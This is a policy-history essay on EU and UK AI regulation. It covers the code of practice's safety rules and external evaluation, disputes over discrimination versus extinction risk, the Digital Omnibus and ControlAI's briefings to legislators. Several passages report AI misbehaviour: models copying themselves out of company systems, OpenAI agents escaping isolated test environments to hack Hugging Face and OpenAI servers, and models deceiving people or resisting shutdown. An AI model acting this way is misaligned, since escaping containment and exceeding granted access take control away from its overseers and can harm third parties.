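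If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It could filter dangerous requests, train the model to refuse them, or release the model to a few approved customers first. It must also protect the model from theft, planning at a minimum for an attack by about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million, and for insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of its systems. The company also has to plan for any other attackers it expects, which for a leading model would presumably include foreign intelligence services.

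The acceptance decision is the weakest part of the procedure, because the company sets its own limits. Two companies could follow the code carefully and reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complained that the most demanding duties still rested on what companies declared about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations.

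The company must give the AI Office its report by the day of release. The office may allow up to 15 more working days if the company is acting in good faith and sends a shorter version immediately. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) would have had companies send reports before making the decisions the reports concerned. The final rule gives officials little chance to raise a problem before customers have the model. Companies don't appear to have to report on models they use only internally, though the framework has to take such models into account.

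After release, the company keeps monitoring the model and normally updates the report on its most capable models every six months. If a model is involved in a serious incident, the company has a fixed time to send the AI Office a first report:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline after the company learns of its involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
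| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

### How the external evaluation clause changed

Negotiators had dropped independent audits from the AI Act in December 2023. The code gave supporters of outside scrutiny another chance to push for it, and the clause on external evaluation became one of the most disputed.

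The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", by the AI Office or other qualified evaluators. It listed no exceptions, though the chairs asked participants when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required outside assessment only when a company could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or when the company lacked the expertise or information to do the assessment itself. A company that looked in good faith for a qualified assessor and found none could rely on its own staff and explain why.

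The chairs said they had made these changes to address participants' concerns. Some participants had wanted stricter rules, and others had wanted outside assessment to be voluntary. Companies in particular had argued that there were too few qualified assessors, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the clause could turn into "a de facto pre-approval regime". The chairs' explanation is unusually direct evidence of corporate influence because it connects a specific objection to a specific change, although the chairs were also responding to everyone else's requests for more detail.

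The companies' success was partly temporary. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that the third draft made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. The industry association techUK (2025) noted the requirement to use independent outside experts. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that technology industry bodies still had "serious issues" with the draft, including "burdensome" external assessments. On 20 March 2025 the think tank interface (2025) called the question "fiercely contested" and argued for strict third-party assessments. FLI was asking the German government for much the same.

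In the final version, outside evaluation is the normal rule again, with two exceptions:

| Version | Outside evaluation before release | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Required | Exceptions left open for discussion |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Required only in two situations | Show that the model added no risk and that its own staff could assess it, or find no qualified assessor |
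| Final code, July 2025 | Required unless an exception applies | Show that the model is as safe as an approved reference model, or find no qualified evaluator after a proper search |

The reference-model exception is narrow. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. A model clearly more capable than its predecessors will rarely qualify, so the exception should mostly help with minor versions and smaller models.

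The other exception could be easier to abuse. A company might advertise for evaluators on terms that few would accept and then report that it had found nobody. The code discourages this by requiring an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. A company without an outside evaluation must also treat the lack of one as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

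The clause still gives the company a lot of control, since it chooses the evaluators and no outsider can stop a release. But the evaluators must have adequate time and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with few safeguards. After release, the company must also give independent evaluators free access. It may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

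It is hard to say which supporters of outside evaluation deserve credit for restoring it. FLI, interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute all asked for it, and several drafters came from organisations that already favoured it. Some leading developers had also voluntarily let AISI and other outsiders test their models, so they would have struggled to argue that outside evaluation was impossible.

### Two studies written for the drafters

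FLI's Risto Uuk led two academic studies that were clearly meant to inform the code. Both appeared in November 2024, during the two weeks participants had to comment on the first draft.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of experts on which safeguards would work. Of 303 invited specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination, 76 replied. They rated 27 measures against four kinds of systemic risk and then chose the ten they thought would work best together.

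Three measures came out ahead. The percentages show how many experts agreed that each would reduce risk, from the lowest to the highest of the four risk areas:

| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts put independent audits among their ten choices. Depending on the risk, between 51% and 78% agreed that a third party should set limits that would force a company to stop. The final code let companies set those limits themselves.

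The survey is better evidence of what safety specialists and academics wanted than of what would work. Only six respondents (7.9%) came from industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, and 38% of respondents were AI safety experts. Uuk and colleagues acknowledged that people who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond. They also told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it, although much of the doubt in Brussels was about whether those conditions would hold.

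Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues reviewed academic literature for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) to find out what researchers meant by systemic risk. They selected 86 of 1,781 documents and sorted the risks into 13 categories, including loss of control, discrimination, environmental damage, concentration of power and harm to animals. They also listed 50 sources of risk. They did not judge how plausible any of the risks were, and they described the taxonomy as a first version based on a rapid review.

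The code includes all three of the survey's leading measures, but this is weak evidence that the survey influenced it. The AI Act already required companies to assess risks and report incidents. Independent testing was already in the code's first draft, published the same day as the survey, and the chairs weakened that clause a month later. The survey may have helped supporters defend the clause in early 2025, because they could cite experts in several fields who agreed with them.

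The taxonomy seems to have had even less effect on the mandatory list, which covers only a few of the taxonomy's 13 categories. Two of its more unusual topics, "non-human welfare" and concentration of power, do appear among the examples that companies must consider when looking for further risks. This suggests the taxonomy had some influence, but other participants could also have asked for these topics.

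The researchers who wrote the studies were also close to some of the people writing the code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the survey, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright, though according to the paper, the work had begun before his appointment and was unrelated to it. Another co-author worked at GovAI, as did Anderljung. These contacts could have helped the findings reach the drafters quickly, but they also mean the survey and the code were not entirely independent.

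### Pressure from companies, lawmakers and Washington

Companies won more in the rest of the code than on external evaluation. The second draft contained performance indicators, such as giving outside assessors access to released models within 30 days of a request, but the chairs dropped them all from the third draft. This made the code shorter and more flexible, but harder to enforce, because deciding whether access was "adequate" takes expertise, while an official with no technical training can check whether a company missed a 30-day limit.

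The Ada Lovelace Institute said the chairs had "considerably diluted" the safeguards between the first and third drafts by narrowing the range of risks and weakening protection for whistleblowers. It added that the code largely repeated what companies already did or had promised to do. The code therefore deserves less credit for safer behaviour. But a company can drop a voluntary practice when a competitor gets ahead, and doing so will be harder if the AI Office expects regular reports.

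The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which belonged to three of the working groups, complained that the third draft moved further from the Act's aims on transparency and fundamental rights. In the same month, several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, that the draft would let companies treat risks to fundamental rights and democracy as optional, and that a code should not narrow a law Parliament had passed. The final text partly addressed their objections by requiring companies to consider these risks, though most are not on the mandatory list.

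The American government objected for a different reason. Bertuzzi reported that it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some basis, because a company that refuses can expect closer scrutiny. But companies were free to refuse, and one of the largest did. There is no clear sign that the complaint changed any particular clause.

### Who signed

The Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. It included 26 companies, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the list had shrunk to 21, for reasons that are unclear. The best-known companies were still on it, along with Anthropic, IBM, Cohere and several small European firms. Many signatories had no model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply, so which companies signed matters more than how many.

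Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had lobbied against binding rules in 2023, both signed the code. Their signatures suggest they found the final rules tolerable, although the safety chapter adds no burden for a company below the threshold.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act, so the AI Office has to judge whatever methods the company uses instead. That takes more work than checking a report against the code, and it gives Meta more room to argue about what the law requires.

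Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. For people worried about extreme risk, this was nearly as good as a full signature. It suggests xAI disliked other parts of the code more than the safety rules. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list of signatories.

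The signatories have continued to meet regularly with the regulator. A task force chaired by the AI Office first met in January 2026 to coordinate how companies apply the code (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). Such meetings can settle practical questions quickly, but they also give companies a chance to influence what words like "adequate" and "appropriate" mean in practice.

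### What the drafters wanted from the Commission

When the code came out, the people who wrote its safety chapter publicly told the Commission that it was not ready to supervise the code. They wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, which had fewer than half that many a year later. They praised the existing staff but wrote that urgent deadlines took up all their time, so it was "nobody's job" to follow the latest AI developments and work out what they meant for the office. They recommended a separate unit of technical specialists to do this.

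The chapter's drafters also worried that the rules would soon cover too many companies. They had written the chapter for the few providers at the frontier, but more and more models were passing the Act's computing threshold. In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the number of models above it at about 25. The drafters warned that there could be hundreds within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for companies to show that a model was no longer among the most capable. Otherwise a small safety unit would have to spend much of its time on models that were no longer especially dangerous.

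## 2023 to 2026: the dispute with human-rights organisations over which AI risks come first

Under the code of practice, a company with one of the most capable models must always assess loss of control, but it has some freedom to decide whether discrimination is serious enough to pursue. Many human-rights organisations think these priorities should be reversed, because AI systems already discriminate against people, while extinction is only a prediction.

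### AlgorithmWatch's case against putting AGI first

AlgorithmWatch, a German and Swiss organisation that investigates automated decisions, published the fullest European version of this argument in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus. They agree that future people matter, but object to how effective altruists and longtermists, who see improving the long-term future as a key moral priority, decide what to work on.

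Their first complaint is that people talk about AGI as if it were inevitable. If it is coming anyway, the only question left is how to make it safe, and citizens never get to decide whether they want it, who should build it or under what limits. This is a good criticism of AI executives who present AGI as a certainty, but it hardly applies to PauseAI or ControlAI, which campaign because they think governments can stop AGI.

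Loi and colleagues also distrust calculations of expected lives saved, because the probabilities come from asking experts for opinions about something that has never happened, and the results hide how little anyone knows. In such a calculation, if 10 trillion people could live in the future, a policy that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 10 million lives on average, which would outweigh almost anything a government could do about biased welfare decisions.

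The critics are right about the false precision, but governments also prepare for nuclear war without reliable odds. The case for acting also doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll among the 8 billion people alive today would be 80 million. Someone who rejects longtermism but accepts the 1% should still be very worried. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely the extreme outcomes are.

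AlgorithmWatch also argues that adding up costs and benefits is a moral choice, whatever the odds of extinction. A policy against extinction looks neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but justifying it this way leaves little room for the view that nobody may violate a person's basic rights just because others would gain more. Loi and colleagues add that such calculations give too much weight to dangers that are easy to model, though they admit that this suspected bias needs empirical research. In their view, human-rights violations could weaken democracy until governments could no longer cooperate against any large threat, and this path to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI.

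Finally, they argue that extinction is a convenient risk for AI companies to discuss, because it doesn't threaten this year's profits. Loi and colleagues support this with job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI, where they found fewer research posts on effects on society than on speculative dangers. They consider the companies' work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons justified, so they accept at least one of the code's four compulsory risks.

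AlgorithmWatch would rather develop ways to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, and test chatbots where people use them. Before regional elections in Germany, it found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates, a problem that an evaluator in San Francisco would probably not have thought to check for.

AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, Kayser-Bril, was blunter in April 2026. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies talk about future catastrophes to make present harms look small and themselves seem the only ones able to control the technology.

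The claim that talk of extinction was a strategy to avoid regulation fits Britain better than the EU. Britain relied on voluntary cooperation, while the EU adopted binding rules on extreme risks despite the companies' lobbying.

### Two academic criticisms of "AI safety"

Deepak P (2024), a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, argued in *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* that the language of safety had already moved EU law away from harm to people. In the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, "safety" mostly meant people's safety and appeared beside health and fundamental rights. By December 2023, the European Parliament was promising in a press release that AI itself would be safe.

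A press release is poor evidence of what a law requires. The same sentence also promised respect for fundamental rights and democracy, and the Act kept its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

Deepak P's point about invisible harm is much better. Suppose the hiring tool built by the firm in Ghent rejects a woman for reasons that correlate with her sex. The tool works as its makers intended and nobody has hacked it, so it could pass ordinary quality and security tests. She can't prove discrimination without an explanation of the decision, so Deepak P wants companies to be open about their code, their training data, the goals they build into a system and the reasons for each decision. Incident reporting would not help her, because nobody would know there had been an incident.

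Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, thinks the field has misunderstood what safety is. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that studies machines together with the people and rules around them. A highly accurate facial recognition system can be dangerous if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Weather models are often wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. Testing only the model therefore can't show that it is safe, and Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an "oxymoron". Simpler systems may be better for work where mistakes can kill.

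Dobbe also criticised the code's drafters for dividing technical and non-technical measures between working groups, because accidents often result from how the two interact. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, similarly want to move attention from the worst possible outcome to how AI is embedded in society.

This argument is most convincing for hiring tools and hospital software, whose effects depend on who uses them and how. It is less convincing for a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. That ability is dangerous almost wherever the model is available, so a regulator can learn a lot by testing the model itself.

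### The reply from people who work on extreme risk

The main reply is that some mistakes can't be corrected. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that if superintelligent AI threatens human existence, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. Someone wrongly deported because of a faulty risk score may never recover what they lost, but a court can still order the government to stop using the score, whereas no court would exist after extinction. The argument is strong if the danger is real, but it can't establish that the danger is real.

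Supporters also say that few others work on extreme risks, so each extra person achieves more. This was plausible in 2022, when hardly anyone from effective altruism worked full time on EU AI policy, but by 2026 the Commission had a unit for AI safety. The argument may still hold for technical research on controlling AI, but it is a weak reason to favour another Brussels think tank.

Their most practical argument is that both sides need the same tools. A regulator that can examine a model for dangerous abilities could also learn to examine it for bias, and the code makes companies report serious harm to fundamental rights as well as models that copy themselves outside the company's systems. But a test finds only the risks it is designed to look for, so sharing tools doesn't settle which risks a company has to test for.

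### Whether concern about one risk reduces concern about another

Critics often call existential risk a distraction. Swoboda and colleagues break this claim into narrower ones, including that talk of extinction increases investment in AI and that it lets executives dominate the policy debate. They find little evidence for either. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, including tobacco.

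They concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data could reduce discrimination but do little to prevent loss of control. Their political examples are mostly American, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

Two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), provide more independent evidence in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their experiment found that people still worried about present harms after exposure to warnings of catastrophe. In a post quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Hoes gave the sample size as 10,800 and said participants consistently put threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses first.

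The experiment is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't answer AlgorithmWatch's complaint about money and staff. People can worry about two risks at once, whereas a foundation can't spend the same euro twice, and an official who spends a week on bioweapons tests has a week less for discrimination. However, many of the donors who pay for work on extinction probably wouldn't otherwise have paid for work on human rights, which weakens the complaint.

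### Who decides what counts as harm

AlgorithmWatch wants the communities that AI affects to help set priorities. People working on extreme risk rely more on technical experts. Dobbe complained that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, written by 96 such experts, did not explain how they chose which risks to include.

Both methods miss some risks. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm can describe the harm, but nobody can testify about losing control of a superintelligent machine, so consulting affected people will tend to overlook new dangers. AI researchers will tend to overlook harms that mostly happen to people unlike themselves. A regulator would do well to ask both groups, but when it can't act on every answer, it still has to decide which group's concerns to address first.

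### Discrimination and fundamental rights in the code

The code's drafters had to make that decision. Their third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional list. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology (CDT) Europe, a digital-rights group, told Kroet that the draft "confirms what many of us had feared".

Campaigners answered the arguments for the change in a joint letter to the Commission, *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025):

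| Argument for the change | Reply in the letter |
|---|---|
| Companies could comply easily by using the safety frameworks they already had | Only one of those frameworks set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material |
| Rights problems arise mainly in finished products, so the firms that build those products should handle them | The AI Act makes model developers address systemic risks whatever duties other firms have |
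| Systemic risks must result from a model's most advanced capabilities | The Act also covers models with an equivalent impact, and its description of systemic risk includes fundamental rights |

The critics seem to have had the better legal argument. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's explanatory text mentions harmful bias and discrimination. But the drafters had some basis for their reading, because the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "high-impact capabilities", which leaves room to argue that bias doesn't count.

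There was also a practical case for treating the risks differently, since Europe already had laws against discrimination and no other law dealt specifically with losing control of AI. But discrimination laws are much less useful to a firm that can't examine the model it bought or an applicant who doesn't know why she was rejected. The letter also warned that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a company had selected, so optional risks could escape independent scrutiny as well.

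The final code was a partial concession, since companies must at least consider fundamental rights when they identify risks (ALLAI, 2025). In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human-rights organisation WITNESS called the result "more balanced" but complained that companies' interests had still come before requests for stronger rights protections.

Some of the drafters came from organisations that work on extreme risk, but that alone can't explain why the team removed large-scale discrimination from the compulsory list, because the same team had put it there in earlier drafts. The letter attributed the removal to "huge pressure" to shorten the code so that as many companies as possible would sign. The drafters' backgrounds may have had more influence on what they kept, since loss of control stayed compulsory.

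### Joint letters

Groups on both sides of the dispute signed the letter. ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, signed it with CDT Europe, the children's-rights group 5Rights and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Pour Demain and The Future Society, which work on extreme risk, also signed. Neither AlgorithmWatch nor FLI did, though FLI had sided with digital-rights groups in earlier disputes over the AI Act.

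Pour Demain and The Future Society had a self-interested reason to sign as well as a principled one, because a code that lets companies choose which risks to cover could later let them leave out loss of control. The letter is some evidence against the claim Loi and colleagues made six months later that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermist methods dominate. The two sides can evidently cooperate to stop companies from weakening a rule, but they have more trouble agreeing on what a regulator should do first.

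### What the incidents of summer 2026 changed

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated environments reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some of OpenAI's own servers. Sam Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

Organisations working on extreme risk pressed governments harder to act immediately. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience called current safeguards "entirely inadequate" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Uuk argued that the Commission could not enforce the AI Act just by asking companies for information.

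Some researchers on corporate accountability reached similar conclusions without mentioning AGI. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should check whether companies were keeping their promises under the code. Pandit suggested that regulators might restrict internet access until a company fixed its safety problems. People worried about loss of control would also support this measure.

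Others saw the same events as a reason to worry less about rebellious machines. Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, argued that the agents were obeying, because they broke out to complete tasks that people had given them, and that the people who set those tasks were responsible. But the usual argument about loss of control also begins with a system that pursues an assigned goal too single-mindedly, so both sides can accept this account and still disagree about what a more capable agent would do.

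AlgorithmWatch argued in a 2025 paper that existing models already needed urgent governance, and that argument holds up fairly well after the incidents. Kayser-Bril's claim that company warnings relied more on science-fiction films than on facts is harder to defend. But Kayser-Bril's suspicion of the companies may have gained supporters in September, when the heads of several of them backed a slower pace of development and Ursula von der Leyen promised to bring leading AI companies together to discuss it. Critics had complained since 2023 that talk of catastrophe gave those companies too much influence over their own regulation.

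The incidents created a lot of urgent work for the AI Office's small safety unit on agents that escape their tests, which left it less time to ask companies about biased models. The incidents gave regulators no new evidence about discrimination.

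## 2025 to mid-2026: deregulation, and safety advocacy without a willing government

While outside experts were still drafting the code of practice, European leaders began to treat the AI Act as a burden on business. Organisations worried about extreme risk had spent years asking for rules, but in 2025 they had to defend the existing ones. In Britain, the government had promised a law but had not passed one.

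### Why governments lost interest

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness at the Commission's request. He described slowing productivity, an ageing population, high energy costs and stronger foreign competition, and argued that complicated digital rules, including the AI Act, held European technology companies back. That November, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" to cut paperwork, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026).

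Draghi's argument is stronger for some parts of the AI Act than for others. A firm of 20 people that sells a hiring tool may struggle to pay for documentation and legal advice. But the duty to test a model for loss of control applies only to companies that can afford to train the largest models, and very few of those companies are European.

The series of government summits that began at Bletchley Park continued in Paris in February 2025 with the AI Action Summit. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, described the loss of "safety" from the name as perhaps the best illustration of how political interest had faded. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Britain complained that the text did not cover national security enough,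 so its refusal was not simply a rejection of safety.

In the same week, the Commission announced it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm. A woman rejected by a biased hiring tool could have used the directive to get the records she needed to prove discrimination. The EU's revised product liability law covers software but mainly compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data.

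The proposal had been stuck for more than two years, and the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement. Still, the timing made the withdrawal look like a concession to Vance. Calls for liability rules returned after the incidents of 2026.

Companies also wanted the AI Act postponed. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, led the EU AI Champions Initiative, which launched at the Paris summit with more than 60 European companies. In July 2025 the initiative published a letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to begin within weeks. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral.

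The companies' complaint about timing was reasonable, because the code of practice was late and many of the technical standards for high-risk systems did not exist. The missing standards justified a wait for high-risk systems, but they did not explain why general-purpose models needed a two-year delay when the code was nearly finished. The Commission published the code that month and let the duties for general-purpose models begin on schedule in August.

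The American government also objected to the code, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Fudan University treats this pressure as part of the background to the EU's change of direction but gives more weight to European worries about competitiveness. The outcome fits that reading, since the EU later delayed the rules for high-risk uses, which many European manufacturers had to follow, but not the rules for general-purpose models, most of whose leading developers are American.

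### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published two digital policy omnibuses (proposals that amend several laws or parts of laws at once), one of which dealt with the AI Act. It had prepared them partly through five "reality check" meetings in which industry representatives far outnumbered those from civil society.

The Commission wanted to postpone the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, until standards and guidance were ready. Parliament and the Council accepted the delay but insisted on fixed dates. A flexible date would have let the Commission decide when a law passed by the other two institutions took effect, and companies would not have known when they had to comply.

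Parliament and the Council also resisted some of the Commission's cuts. Under the AI Act, a company that decides its product is not high-risk, even though it falls in a listed area such as hiring, must still register it in a public database. The Commission proposed to drop this duty. The EU's data protection authorities warned in January 2026 that companies would then claim the exemption too freely, and the Council's position in March restored the duty. The authorities also opposed looser rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, and both Parliament and the Council agreed with them. The authorities probably had some influence, though Parliament and the Council also had reasons to protect a compromise they had negotiated themselves.

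Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. Parliament and the Council both added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed the ban, but in January it opened an investigation into such images made with Grok, the AI model on Elon Musk's platform X.

Despite that majority, the negotiations broke down in the spring. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, the centre-right in Parliament, with German support, wanted machinery and medical devices regulated under their own safety laws instead of the AI Act. The centre-left and several governments refused. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI, but his Social Democratic coalition partners disagreed. A day before the meeting, Social Democrats in the German parliament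 sent their colleagues in Brussels a letter arguing that the change would leave gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones.

The negotiators had to agree before 2 August, when the original high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
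|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on nudifier apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

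In the hiring example, the delay reversed the situation people had complained about in 2021. The American developer of the language model now had duties that the Commission could enforce, while the firm in Ghent that turned the model into a hiring tool had another 16 months to prepare. This was tolerable for organisations worried about extreme risk but a serious loss for human-rights organisations, because job applicants would wait longer for the AI Act's main protections against biased tools.

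### What safety organisations got from it

Safety organisations mainly needed the Omnibus not to weaken the chapter on general-purpose models, and the chapter's timetable survived. They can claim little of the credit, because the chapter's duties already applied when the Commission made its proposal and most of the leading developers had signed the code. Draghi himself had asked in September 2025 to pause only the high-risk rules.

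Anthropic's Mythos model also made the chapter easier to defend. During the spring negotiations, Parliament's internal market committee invited the company to a hearing about the model, which Anthropic had decided not to release because it was so good at finding security flaws. In an article summarised by the Future of Life Institute, Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain noted that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. AISI published its tests within six days. Farrell wanted Europe to combine Britain's technical expertise with the EU's legal powers, and to strengthen outside evaluation, the scientific panel and the advisory forum.

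In a separate appeal, 35 organisations and researchers complained that the advisory forum still did not exist seven months after applications closed. They called this a missed opportunity to test the Omnibus, since the forum is civil society's only formal role in implementing the Act. The Commission announced the forum's members in June, too late for them to affect most of the negotiation. The forum was a useful gain, but the AI Act had already required it.

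### Whittlestone's three paths

Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed that safety organisations respond to uninterested governments in three ways at once.

One approach is to accept the government's priorities and look for measures that also reduce AI risk. A minister who cares about growth might pay for AI that speeds up vaccine development, which would also help against an engineered virus. Institutes that test models can help a government spot commercial opportunities as well as dangers. Preparing for a large AI-enabled cyberattack makes sense whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction. Whittlestone insists that the benefit to the government's own priorities must be real, because an adviser who invents one loses the official's trust.

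This approach suits small organisations because they don't have to change anyone's mind first. It also explains why AISI survived a change of government and a new name. But it works badly for measures that cost companies money and have few benefits besides safety, such as a duty to delay a dangerous model. If safety organisations proposed only what ministers already wanted, nobody would ask for those measures.

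The second path is to prepare policies that have no chance today and wait for an incident or a new government. Whittlestone suggested that an AI failure might soon revive political interest, which is roughly what happened in the summer of 2026. The centre had called for incident reporting in 2024, for example, and Burnham made quick reporting one of his principles in November 2026. By then the idea was also in the EU code and many other organisations had adopted it, so the centre can't claim it as its own success, but ministers had existing proposals to build on.

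The third path is to increase political interest by making better arguments to politicians or the public. It assumes that people would care more if they knew more, which Whittlestone considers reasonable but limited. A minister may fully understand the risk and still decide that investment matters more. ControlAI tested this approach on a larger scale than any other group in Britain.

### How ControlAI briefed legislators

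ControlAI began contacting British legislators in autumn 2024 without knowing anyone in Parliament. Its staff wrote to as many legislators as they could to ask for meetings, which two staff members usually attended. They explained the risk of extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and asked the legislator to support a short public statement.

The statement says that leading scientists and AI executives want the world to treat preventing extinction from AI as a priority. It welcomes specialised AI for science and public services but warns that superintelligence would endanger national and global security. It asks Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation" on the most powerful systems. The request was clever because a Labour MP could sign it without opposing Labour policy.

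García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that MPs and their staff warned early on that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept it. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and numbers then grew steadily with each round of briefings. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to get.

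García Martínez, who led the work, concluded that campaigners should not abandon a central message after a few discouraging reactions. That worked for ControlAI, but campaigns that ignored similar warnings and failed are less likely to publish their lessons. Some of her other advice is easier to apply elsewhere:

- A legislator's background mattered more than their party. Someone who had studied computer science or worked on related legislation asked different questions.
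- Legislators wanted to know what they personally could do next. One interrupted a briefing to say that awareness alone was no use.
- Campaigners should decide in advance which parts of a proposal they would give up, and tell every party the same thing.
- Admitting uncertainty earned more trust than sounding confident.

In the briefings, García Martínez found that many politicians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist being shut down. An MP may have only two to five staff to cover every subject, so a clear explanation of how developers train models is useful. But ControlAI also tells MPs that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, which is much more contested. A small office can't easily check which parts of a briefing most experts accept. German ministers had the same difficulty in 2023 when Aleph Alpha explained language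 models to them.

### How many it met and how many signed

García Martínez counted 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 of them with legislators in person and the rest with staff only. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the total and members of the House of Lords 35%. Most of the others came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Later figures come from Andrea's *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* and *Superintelligent AI*, on ControlAI's website.

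| Date | Briefings | British supporters |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings in Britain | More than 100 |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers in all countries | More than 110 |
| May 2026 | More than 160 meetings in Britain | 125 |
| August 2026 | More than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the US, Canada and Germany | More than 125 |

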